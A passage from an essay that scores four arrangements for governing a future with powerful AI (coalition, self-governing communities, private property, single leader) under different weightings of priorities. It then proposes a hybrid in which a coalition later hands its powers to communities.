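A simple score shows how far the ranking depends on priorities. If poor counts as 0, mixed as 1 and good as 2, and all four questions matter equally, the coalition and the communities both score 4, private property 2 and the single leader 1. Let *S*, *B* and *T* be the weights on the spread of power, the range of beings who hold it and the timing of decisions. The coalition then comes out ahead of the communities if

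*2T > S + B*

The fourth question doesn't matter here because both have the same score on it.

Someone who expects an early mistake to be permanent, or fears that many independent actors will cause a catastrophe, should give timing the most weight and prefer the coalition. If timing outweighs the spread of power and the method of decision combined, even the single leader ranks above private property. Someone who cares most about freedom from domination, or about making room for many moral outlooks, should prefer the communities. No set of weights puts the single leader or private property first, because the coalition does at least as well as both in every column.

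A reader who judges the arrangements differently may reach a different result. Someone who thinks the coalition would soon become an American dictatorship should score it like the single leader. Someone who thinks any central authority would become a tyranny should also doubt the communities, since a central authority has to protect people's ability to leave them, and may prefer private property despite its faults. The single leader comes first only for someone who has strong evidence that the leader is wise and will keep the promise, and who thinks a coalition would move too slowly to prevent a disaster.

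Adding scores can also hide a fatal weakness, since one bad factor may spoil the whole future. The coalition and the communities each have a poor entry, but their weaknesses differ, so a society might combine the two arrangements. A coalition could govern during the dangerous years while admitting more countries, then hand most of its powers to self-governing communities, keeping only those needed to protect people's freedom to leave and to prevent irreversible acts. For this to work, the members would have to give up power after winning it, as the single leader promised to do. They are more likely to keep their word if six founders must agree before the project can use its AI, and if the countries waiting for their share of power already hold some of the keys.
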